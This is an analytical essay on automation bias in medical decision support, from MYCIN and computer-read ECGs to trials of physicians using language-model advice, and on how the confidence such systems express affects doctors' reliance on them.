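In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (Dijkstra, 1999), 36 of 71 people agreed with the expert system every time it was wrong. They reported less mental effort than the other 35, remembered less about the advice and thought the cases were easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had trusted the system and hardly studied its advice. People weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so the experiment can't rule out that those who found the task dull both skimmed the advice and agreed with it. In either case, an explanation is unlikely to help users notice an error if they don't read it.

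An earlier experiment suggests why people might trust such a system. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) gave 84 people the same arguments, attributed either to a computer or to a human adviser. People thought the expert system was more objective and rational than the human adviser. They also found a problem easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and appeared as if-then rules like MYCIN's.

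*Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and colleagues, 1999) reports the largest trial of the period, which used real diagnostic programs. The researchers recruited 216 doctors and senior medical students at three universities but lost one participant's data. Each participant worked through 9 of 36 difficult cases, first alone and then with either ILIAD or QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-1. Participants listed the correct diagnosis in 39.5 percent of cases before using the program and 45.4 percent afterward.

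That gain of 5.9 points is a net figure. Participants added the correct diagnosis in 232 cases and dropped it in 117, losing about 15 percent of the correct diagnoses they had started with. Some of these losses may not have been overreliance, since a participant might have dropped a diagnosis that the program also listed. The study also had no group that reconsidered the cases without the program, and a second look alone could have changed some answers.

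ILIAD showed an estimated probability beside each diagnosis, while QMR ranked diagnoses using five-point ratings. Participants' diagnoses improved more with QMR (an effect size of .45, compared with .20 for ILIAD). Displaying probabilities was not enough to make ILIAD the more useful program, but the programs differed in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the probabilities did harm.

Hospital electrocardiogram (ECG) machines can print a computer interpretation on every tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, had residents read tracings with and without this interpretation. They identified 55.4 percent of the findings correctly with it and 48.9 percent without it. When the computer was wrong, however, they were almost twice as likely to agree with its error if they had seen its interpretation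 (67.7 percent of the time, compared with 34.6 percent).

The 34.6 percent also matters because doctors sometimes make the same mistake as a computer without seeing its answer, so the rate of agreement with wrong advice overstates how much of the error the advice caused.

Wrong advice can also change a decision without changing the diagnosis. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) gave 105 residents the same ECG, with or without an incorrect computer reading. The reading had no measurable effect on how the residents interpreted the ECG. But 30 percent of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10 percent of the others. The residents may have treated the reading as a second opinion that made them more willing to act. The study used only one ECG, but it shows that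 an experiment can miss part of the harm if it asks doctors only for a diagnosis.

### Physicians and flawed answers from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 percent chose to consult them, according to a summary in *NEJM Clinician*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

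Physicians given the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the second group. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice the average difference.

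The trial shows that the quality of the advice mattered, even to physicians trained in how models fail. Because no group worked without advice, it doesn't show how much the flawed advice hurt them compared with having none. If physicians working alone would have scored 80 percent, for example, correct advice would have raised scores by about 5 points and flawed advice would have lowered them by about 7. If they would have scored 73 percent, the flawed advice would have done no net harm, and the whole difference between the groups would have come from the benefit of correct advice.

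Underreliance also appears in the research. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes an earlier randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. Physicians may have rejected correct answers or asked the model poor questions. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, also summarized there, AI assistance improved physicians' performance, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

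### Explanations and sources from language models

A language model can produce a fluent explanation for any diagnosis, right or wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the form of the explanation affects diagnostic accuracy. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

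Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning did best, 12.2 percentage points above the control group. The other two groups did not do significantly better than the control group. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that detailed reasoning helps physicians find and correct a model's errors, but other results in the study give this little support. GPT-4's own diagnoses were correct 80 percent of the time when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75 percent in the plain format and 65 percent for the first diagnosis on the list. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the three formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30 percent of the time with either the plain or the step-by-step format.

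When the first diagnosis on the list of five and its explanation were both wrong, the radiologists gave that diagnosis 80 percent of the time. This result is more surprising, because a list shows uncertainty more openly than a single diagnosis does, and doctors are used to thinking in such lists. The formats produced errors on different cases, and the list's errors may have been harder to spot, but the result gives no reason to think that showing alternatives protects against a wrong first diagnosis.

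Other studies suggest that explanations do little to protect users from wrong advice. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

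Sources should be easier to check than reasoning, because a doctor can compare a cited passage with the answer. Chanda and colleagues tested this with CORA, a language-model system that answers questions about skin diseases and cites passages from medical guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw CORA's answer and the passages. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

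The interesting cases are the 219 decisions in which either CORA or the physician, but not both, was right at first:

| Who was right at first | Did the physician think a passage supported CORA's answer? | Physician's final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Yes | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| CORA | No | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician | Yes | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Physician | No | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when no passage seemed to support it. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question, and the physicians did not reliably notice when that evidence was missing.

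However, the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Those who already found the answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it, so the citations did not necessarily change their minds. The most worrying figure also comes from just 23 decisions.

The same table shows a good deal of underreliance, which the paper's title does not mention. Physicians rejected 61 correct answers from CORA and abandoned 17 correct answers of their own. CORA was right in about 87.5 percent of all 736 decisions and the physicians in 82.6 percent, so they would have done better by accepting every answer it gave. Abandoning a correct answer is worse for the patient than rejecting a correction, though, because it introduces an error the doctor would not have made without the system, while rejecting a correction only leaves the doctor's original error in place.

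### Does showing uncertainty reduce overreliance?

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024) is the best-known early test with a language model. In the study, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with the system less and got more questions right. Further analysis suggested that they had followed fewer wrong answers, although they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that first-person wording works better, because one effect can be significant and another not, even when the real difference between them is small.

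*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested a numerical warning on 72 physicians with AI training. The physicians assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light for each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

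This is encouraging, but the published result combines cases with correct and incorrect advice into a single score, so physicians might have resisted more of the errors while also rejecting some correct advice. The trial also can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The researchers produced the rating by averaging the judgments of three models from different families, rather than using ChatGPT's own stated confidence. Those models were judging errors that people had inserted. If ChatGPT made a mistake by itself, because a case was confusing or its training text was wrong, the other models might make the same mistake, and the light would then be green.

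The 100 patients from the start of the section can show how good a warning has to be. Suppose the aid displays a red light when it is unsure, and the doctor follows its advice except when the light is red. Let w be the share of the aid's wrong answers that get a red light, and r the share of its right answers that do. If the light is equally likely to come on whether or not the doctor could have diagnosed the patient alone, the total is

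correct = 80 + 12w - 22r

| Wrong answers with a red light | Right answers with a red light | Total correct |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10% | 86.8 |
| 50% | 10% | 83.8 |
| 0% | 0% | 80 |
| 25% | 25% | 77.5 |

A warning helps this doctor only if w/r, the red light's likelihood ratio, is above 22/12, or about 1.8. In the bottom row, the light comes on at random. It still saves 3 of the doctor's own correct answers from overreliance, but it loses 5.5 correct answers from the aid. The light would look like a success in an experiment that counted only the wrong advice people resisted.

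An overconfident display causes a different problem. If the light never turns red, a doctor who trusts it always follows the aid and gets 80 patients right. The doctor in the earlier table who judged the aid fairly well got 84 right without a light, and would get 4 fewer right by trusting this one. Even the light in the second row, which is five times as likely to turn red for a wrong answer as for a right one, would leave that doctor no better off if it replaced the doctor's judgment instead of adding to it.

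The better the aid is compared with its user, the more reliable a warning must be to be worth following. In the CORA experiment, only CORA was right at first in 171 decisions, and only the physician was in 48. Following a warning would therefore have helped only if it was more than about 3.6 times as common when CORA was wrong as when it was right. A lack of supporting passages worked as a kind of warning, but it was only 1.8 times as common when CORA was wrong. Physicians who followed this cue strictly would have been right in 146 of the 219 decisions, compared with 171 if they had always accepted CORA's answer.

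This calculation assumes that a doctor who sees a warning falls back on unaided judgment. A doctor could instead order a test, consult a colleague or look up the answer. If that check is reliable and easy enough to repeat, a warning is worth showing even when the machine is usually better than the doctor. Users may still skip the check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. When they believed the suggestions came from an AI, they corrected fewer of the wrong ones if correcting them took more effort or if they viewed AI favorably.

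### Short tasks and planted errors

Most of these experiments lasted no more than an hour or two and used written cases instead of real patients. The physicians could not examine anyone or wait a day to see whether a symptom changed, and they faced no consequences for mistakes. People paid for a short online task have even less reason to check an answer carefully, so they may follow wrong advice more often than a doctor with a real patient would. But a doctor who consults the same system every day for a year may eventually check it less than any participant did in one session, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

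The error rate was also unusually high. Half of the recommendations in the flawed group of the 2025 trial were wrong, so physicians who noticed one planted error had good reason to look for others. Users of a system that is wrong in only one case in fifty get little practice at finding mistakes. Planted errors can also be easier or harder to recognize than a model's own, depending on who writes them.

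Doctors also seem to follow wrong computer advice when treating real patients. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined the records of 988 primary care patients in Sweden for whom ECG software had reported one of these two heart rhythm disorders. The software was wrong about 89 of them. The doctors left 36 of those errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received blood-thinning treatment that they did not need.

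## Systems in use: what happened to expressed confidence in practice

MYCIN's builders planned to test the program on hospital wards but never did, so no doctor relied on its certainty factors in routine care. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter in a book on the project's history, gives their reasons, almost none of which concern uncertainty.

### Why MYCIN stayed in the laboratory

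The MYCIN team had evidence that doctors often chose antibiotics badly, but most doctors seemed satisfied with their own choices. A doctor who did want advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer 50 or 60 questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that another Stanford computer already held. When the machine was busy, the program paused between questions, and a session could take 30 minutes to an hour. *Major Lessons from This Work* adds that doctors would rather phone a specialist, and that asking a machine for help made them uncomfortable.

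The team also had reasons to stop. Two of its medical experts, Axline and Yu, were leaving Stanford, money to add medical knowledge was hard to find, and the programmers wanted to fix MYCIN's flaws in a new system. Active work on the program ended in late 1978. Within five years, new antibiotics had made its knowledge badly out of date. Its numbers would have looked just as exact, since a doctor who saw .96 beside gentamicin couldn't tell from it when the laboratory had tested its samples.

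MYCIN's builders did not include certainty factors among their reasons for expecting doctors to reject the program. This doesn't show that doctors would have understood them, because doctors who never used the program had no chance to misread them. Later programs also struggled to get doctors to use them. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* observes that computer aids had still not been shown to improve diagnosis significantly in real settings, mainly because consulting them took too long.

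### ONCOCIN: advice without certainty factors

The Stanford group chose the subject of its next program, ONCOCIN, partly to avoid these problems. ONCOCIN helped doctors treat cancer patients enrolled in experimental chemotherapy plans, called protocols. Doctors at Stanford's oncology clinic began using it in May 1981.

ONCOCIN's designers left out inexact reasoning. A footnote in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains that they wanted a working program soon and so avoided major theoretical problems. This was easier because each protocol was a written document that specified much of the treatment. Nobody could be sure that a protocol would help a particular patient, but the program only had to work out what the protocol required.

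After examining a patient, the doctor spent five to seven minutes at a terminal filling in a screen that looked like the clinic's paper form. The program then proposed drug doses and tests, with a brief justification for whichever dose the doctor selected. The doctor could accept the proposal or change it. This replaced the doctor's usual paperwork, and learning the system took about half an hour.

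The first version asked doctors to justify even tiny changes to a dose, such as adjusting it to fit the available pill sizes. Doctors found this too strict. The team's oncologists then set a range for each drug within which changes didn't matter, and the program stopped asking about those changes. It also repeated the dose from the previous visit if it was still acceptable. The ranges showed how precise the advice was in milligrams, which doctors can use more easily than a degree of belief. But doctors noticed the ranges mainly because the program no longer asked them to justify small changes.

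ONCOCIN gave one warning about itself, before a session started, if the computer was likely to be slow. Doctors appreciated the warning and often went ahead anyway. It appeared only when there was a problem, and doctors could act on it.

The addition of a printer may have done more than any other feature to make ONCOCIN popular. Once the system could print a note of the visit, doctors no longer had to dictate one, and they immediately found it more attractive. ONCOCIN's popularity is therefore an unreliable measure of trust in its advice, because it partly reflects how much doctors disliked dictation.

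The group was also experimenting with a version that let doctors propose their own treatment plan and interrupted only if it was significantly worse than the program's. With such a program, silence is a judgment, but the doctor can't tell whether it means that the plan is good or that the program has missed something.

### The oracle and the user

Randolph Miller and Fred Masarie, who worked on INTERNIST-1's successor QMR, criticized the consultation format in a 1990 article, *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*. In the "Greek Oracle" model, a doctor who can't make a diagnosis gives a program the facts, answers its questions and waits for a verdict. Miller and Masarie objected that the doctor knows far more about the patient than the program does and should stay in charge. They wanted doctors to use programs as tools, taking the useful information and ignoring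 the rest.

Expressions of confidence play a different role when the system is used as a tool rather than an oracle. An oracle's user has little to go on besides the verdict and any number attached to it. A tool's user can explore alternatives and look up how well each one fits, but also has to notice when the output is doubtful. In the trial by Friedman and colleagues, users of QMR and ILIAD sometimes dropped correct diagnoses.

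The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years observing the researchers in artificial intelligence and medical computing who developed such systems, and found that they built their own assumptions into their programs without noticing. *New Bottles, Old Wine* (1996) describes a system meant to explain migraine to patients. Its designers wanted to serve patients, but they treated formal medical knowledge as the knowledge that counted, so the system largely reflected what doctors thought patients should know.

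Forsythe closely observed only a few projects, so her work can't show how common the problem was or how it affected users' decisions. It does suggest a reason MYCIN's team could spend a week arguing about what a .1 meant to the person writing a rule, yet leave no record of asking a doctor what it meant on the screen.

### The Leeds program in eight centers

Unlike MYCIN, the Leeds program for abdominal pain was used in ordinary hospitals. Adams and colleagues tested it in eight British centers with more than 250 doctors, comparing 4,075 patients seen before the computers arrived with 12,662 seen afterward. Doctors were supposed to fill in a structured form, and the program compared the patient with 6,000 earlier patients from 13 countries.

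| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| First doctor missed a need for emergency surgery | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Appendix already burst at operation (appendicitis patients) | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths could easily have been chance (p = .34), but the other improvements were large and statistically significant.

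Part of the gain in accuracy came from doctors giving a diagnosis more often. The first doctor gave no diagnosis for 14 percent of patients before the trial and 2 percent afterward, and Adams and colleagues counted each blank as an error. Among patients who were given a diagnosis, accuracy rose from about 53 to 67 percent, a gain of 14 points instead of 20. This may understate the improvement, because doctors were now diagnosing patients they would once have left undiagnosed, who were probably harder cases. But some blanks may have been honest admissions of doubt, which this scoring, like that of most language model tests, did not distinguish from wrong answers.

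The computer was also introduced alongside forms and feedback to doctors on their own performance. In four of the centers, Adams and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the three by dividing 112 doctors into groups that received different combinations of them.

| What the doctors had | First diagnosis correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before the trial) | 45.7% |
| Forms | 56.7% |
| Forms and computer | 64.8% |
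| Forms, computer and feedback | at least 68% in every hospital |

A paper form therefore accounted for 11 of the first 19 points. It made the doctor ask every patient the same questions, which is useful whether or not anyone calculates a probability. Adams and colleagues called it "facile" to credit the computer with the entire improvement, because the package had also motivated inexperienced doctors to do the work properly.

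The design had other weaknesses. The researchers didn't randomly assign patients, because the system was meant to change how doctors worked and a doctor can't unlearn that for alternate patients. People also tend to do better when they know they're being studied, though the researchers staggered the changes in the four centers to allow for this. Doctors got the computer's analysis in about three quarters of the cases where the researchers encouraged them to. A research assistant ran the program for them in about 40 percent of those cases.

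Even a perfect comparison between the second and third rows of the table would only have measured the effect of the computer's whole output, which included a list of diseases, their order and a percentage for each. To isolate the percentages, the trial would have needed a group of doctors who saw the same list without them. Nor did Adams and colleagues report whether doctors were more likely to accept a diagnosis at 95 percent than one at 60, or how often diagnoses at each level proved correct. The program's leading diagnosis was right in 68 percent of the cases in which doctors used it, far below the 92 percent it had achieved at Leeds in 1971, so its percentages needed checking again. (The program skipped cases that the doctor considered obvious. Including them would have raised the figure to just over 70 percent.)

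### Computer-read electrocardiograms

Electrocardiogram (ECG) machines put graded phrases into everyday medicine. In 1982 one manufacturer built its analysis program, 12SL, into the machine, where it produced an interpretation at the bedside in less than ten seconds. The doctor didn't have to type anything or ask for advice.

The program sometimes qualifies a diagnosis with "possible" or "cannot rule out". GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Statement of Validation and Accuracy* (2007) describes a study that allows a rare check on what such words are worth. It included 734 patients with a healed myocardial infarction (damage from an earlier heart attack) and 406 with normal hearts, as established by a separate examination of the heart and its arteries. If every mention of an infarction counted as a positive result, the program caught 70 percent of the infarctions and correctly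 cleared 92 percent of the normal patients. If the qualified statements didn't count, the figures were 54 and 98 percent. The numbers of patients follow from these percentages:

| What the program printed | Infarction | Normal | Share with an infarction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infarction, unqualified | 396 | 8 | 98% |
| Infarction, "possible" or "cannot rule out" | 118 | 24 | 83% |
| No infarction | 220 | 374 | 37% |

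The qualifiers were useful evidence for doctors. An unqualified statement was about 27 times as common in patients with an infarction as in normal patients, while a qualified one was only about 2.7 times as common.

But a doctor can't infer the probability of an infarction from the program's wording alone. Almost two thirds of the patients in this study had one. If only 5 percent of a clinic's patients did, the same likelihood ratios would give a probability of about 59 percent after an unqualified statement and 12 percent after a qualified one. The British general practitioners in O'Brien's survey read "possible" as about 25 percent, which would be far too low for the study's patients and about double the correct figure for the clinic's. The study also excluded patients with any of several other heart and lung conditions, so the program may do worse in ordinary use.

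Each manufacturer had its own vocabulary. *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Mason, Hancock and Gettes, 2007) proposed a common list of 117 main statements for three American heart associations. Its modifiers include "borderline", "possible" and "probable", but not "cannot rule out". The list also uses "suggests" for a disease that probably explains the tracing and "consider" for one that might be connected with it.

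The list standardized the words but not the criteria for using them. Mason and colleagues thought a single set of criteria would be very valuable but didn't believe the field could agree on one yet. Two machines could therefore print "possible" based on different criteria. MYCIN, by contrast, had fixed cutoffs for its phrases, though nobody could say exactly what the numbers behind them measured.

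The danger of a condition can also affect how a system words its diagnosis, as it did when MYCIN's specialists gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight. The Japanese *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* suggests that developers sometimes set their criteria a little too broadly because they fear missing a serious disease. It sorts 1,524 inappropriate computer readings into six types, of which over-diagnosis was the most common. In one example, the machine diagnosed an acute heart attack in a healthy 37-year-old man who had an ECG for a medical check at work. A doctor who treats such a statement purely as evidence will overestimate the probability of disease, because the statement's strength partly reflects how harmful it would be to miss the disease.

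### What doctors did with the readings

*The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025) compared one machine's readings of 526 patients with human readings that two cardiologists had checked. About 39 percent of the machine's readings contained an error, and false alarms and missed abnormalities were about equally common. The machine was wrong for 46 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 32 percent of younger ones. The count included any wrong or missing finding, so not all of these errors were dangerous.

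GE's ECG program labels every interpretation "unconfirmed" until a physician has edited it. The label reminds doctors to check, but it doesn't show which readings most need checking. GE Healthcare quotes a hospital study by Poon in which doctors corrected the computer's description of the heart rhythm in 7.8 percent of ECGs from patients without an active pacemaker and 75.2 percent of those with one. Both groups would carry the same GE label. GE could have printed a much more useful warning on the second group's ECGs, because the machine usually detects the pacemaker itself.

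The Swedish study *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* found a similar difference between two diagnoses. The computer was wrong in 7 percent of its atrial fibrillation readings and 34 percent of its atrial flutter readings. A doctor who knew these figures would have had good reason to get a second opinion on every flutter reading. In nine of the cases where the computer was wrong, the doctor consulted a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time.

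Doctors in that study corrected only 53 percent of the errors for which the records contained their own interpretation. The study cites two earlier hospital studies that found correction rates of 76 and 85 percent. The difference may reflect the readers' skill, since the Swedish doctors were general practitioners, but the studies also used different machines and patients. None of them compared readings with and without a qualifier.

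A comparison of doctors' error rates after "possible" and after firmer readings would be hard to interpret. The machine prints "possible" when the tracing is ambiguous, and ambiguous tracings are harder for doctors too. If doctors made more mistakes after "possible", the word might be confusing them, or the cases might be difficult. Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti avoided this problem in their experiment by showing residents the same tracings with and without the computer's reading, which hospitals seldom do.

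Reviews such as *Computer interpreted electrocardiograms benefits and limitations* (2017) recommend that an experienced reader confirm every interpretation, because inexperienced doctors may accept the machine's mistakes. But Emergency Medicine Cases' *ECG Computer interpretation errors* warns that cardiologists who review ECGs of patients they aren't treating are more likely to accept the computer's reading and are less accurate as a result. A confirmed interpretation may therefore have been checked only for obvious errors by a busy reader.

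GE Healthcare cites a study of more than 20,000 ECGs in which the computer and physician agreed 90.4 percent of the time. If the physicians saw the computer's reading first, some of that agreement came from its influence on them. An accuracy figure calculated from such records would be too high, and any confidence statement based on it would be too strong.

The machine's stated uncertainty can also get lost after the doctor has read the report. The Swedish researchers note that a diagnosis tends to "stick" to a patient. Once someone has copied "atrial fibrillation" into the record, the next doctor may see neither the tracing nor any qualifier the machine attached to the diagnosis.

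### What chatbots show their users

Chatbots are more like ECG machines than MYCIN in that people get an answer within seconds, with any uncertainty expressed mostly in words. In 2025, the ChatGPT and Claude apps both displayed a short notice that the chatbot could make mistakes and that users should check its answers. An answer might include a hedge, links to sources or a refusal, but rarely a percentage unless the user asked for one.

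The notice has the same weakness as "unconfirmed". It appears with every answer, right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio is 1. It may make people more careful in general, but it can't help them decide which answers to check.

The companies set a higher standard for their models in their own documents. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, the model should not convey more or less confidence than it has.

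OpenAI's ranking is sensible, but an order alone can't determine when a model should hedge. Suppose a plain correct answer earns 1 point, a hedged correct answer .7, declining 0, a hedged error -.5 and a confident error -2 (the values are invented). To maximize its expected score, a model should decline if its chance of being right is below 42 percent, hedge between 42 and 83 percent, and answer plainly above that. If a confident error loses 5 points instead of 2, the model should hedge up to 94 percent, even though the ranking is the same. A wrong film recommendation and a wrong drug dose deserve different penalties, so hedges from a model that follows this ranking well would still indicate different chances of being right in different conversations.

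Medical disclaimers, such as a statement that the model can't replace a doctor, have almost disappeared from AI models' answers. Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave successive generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images and searched the outputs for these disclaimers. The share of answers to questions that included one fell from 26.3 percent among models from 2022 to about 1 percent among those from 2025. For images, the share fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to about 1 percent in 2025.

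A disclaimer doesn't tell users how confident a model is, and a model can attach one to a correct answer. If the old disclaimers appeared at random, losing them took away a reminder but no information about which answers were wrong. They may also have irritated users who saw them constantly, much as ONCOCIN's demands for justification irritated doctors. Still, someone who reads a fluent interpretation of a chest X-ray with no disclaimer has one less reason to show the X-ray to a doctor. The study measured what the models wrote, so it can't show whether patients were harmed or whether the notice in the app made up for the missing disclaimers.

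A general notice doesn't help users choose between chatbots. Suppose one chatbot gives wrong answers to 10 percent of questions about how to vote and another to 30 percent. If both display the same notice, a voter can't tell which to trust less. Even someone who knew both error rates wouldn't know how sure each wrong answer sounded, whether the voter believed it, or whether anyone missed a deadline because of it.

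A company could learn more by randomly assigning users to see the same answers with or without a confidence display. This would be much easier than it was for the Leeds group, because software can assign the display and no doctors need retraining. Without such an experiment, comparisons over time are hard to interpret, since a new version of a chatbot may change the model, the wording and the use of web sources together. Even with an experiment, the company would mostly see what users did next in the app. A chatbot's developer seldom learns whether a user took the medicine, whereas Adams and colleagues followed every patient until discharge or death.
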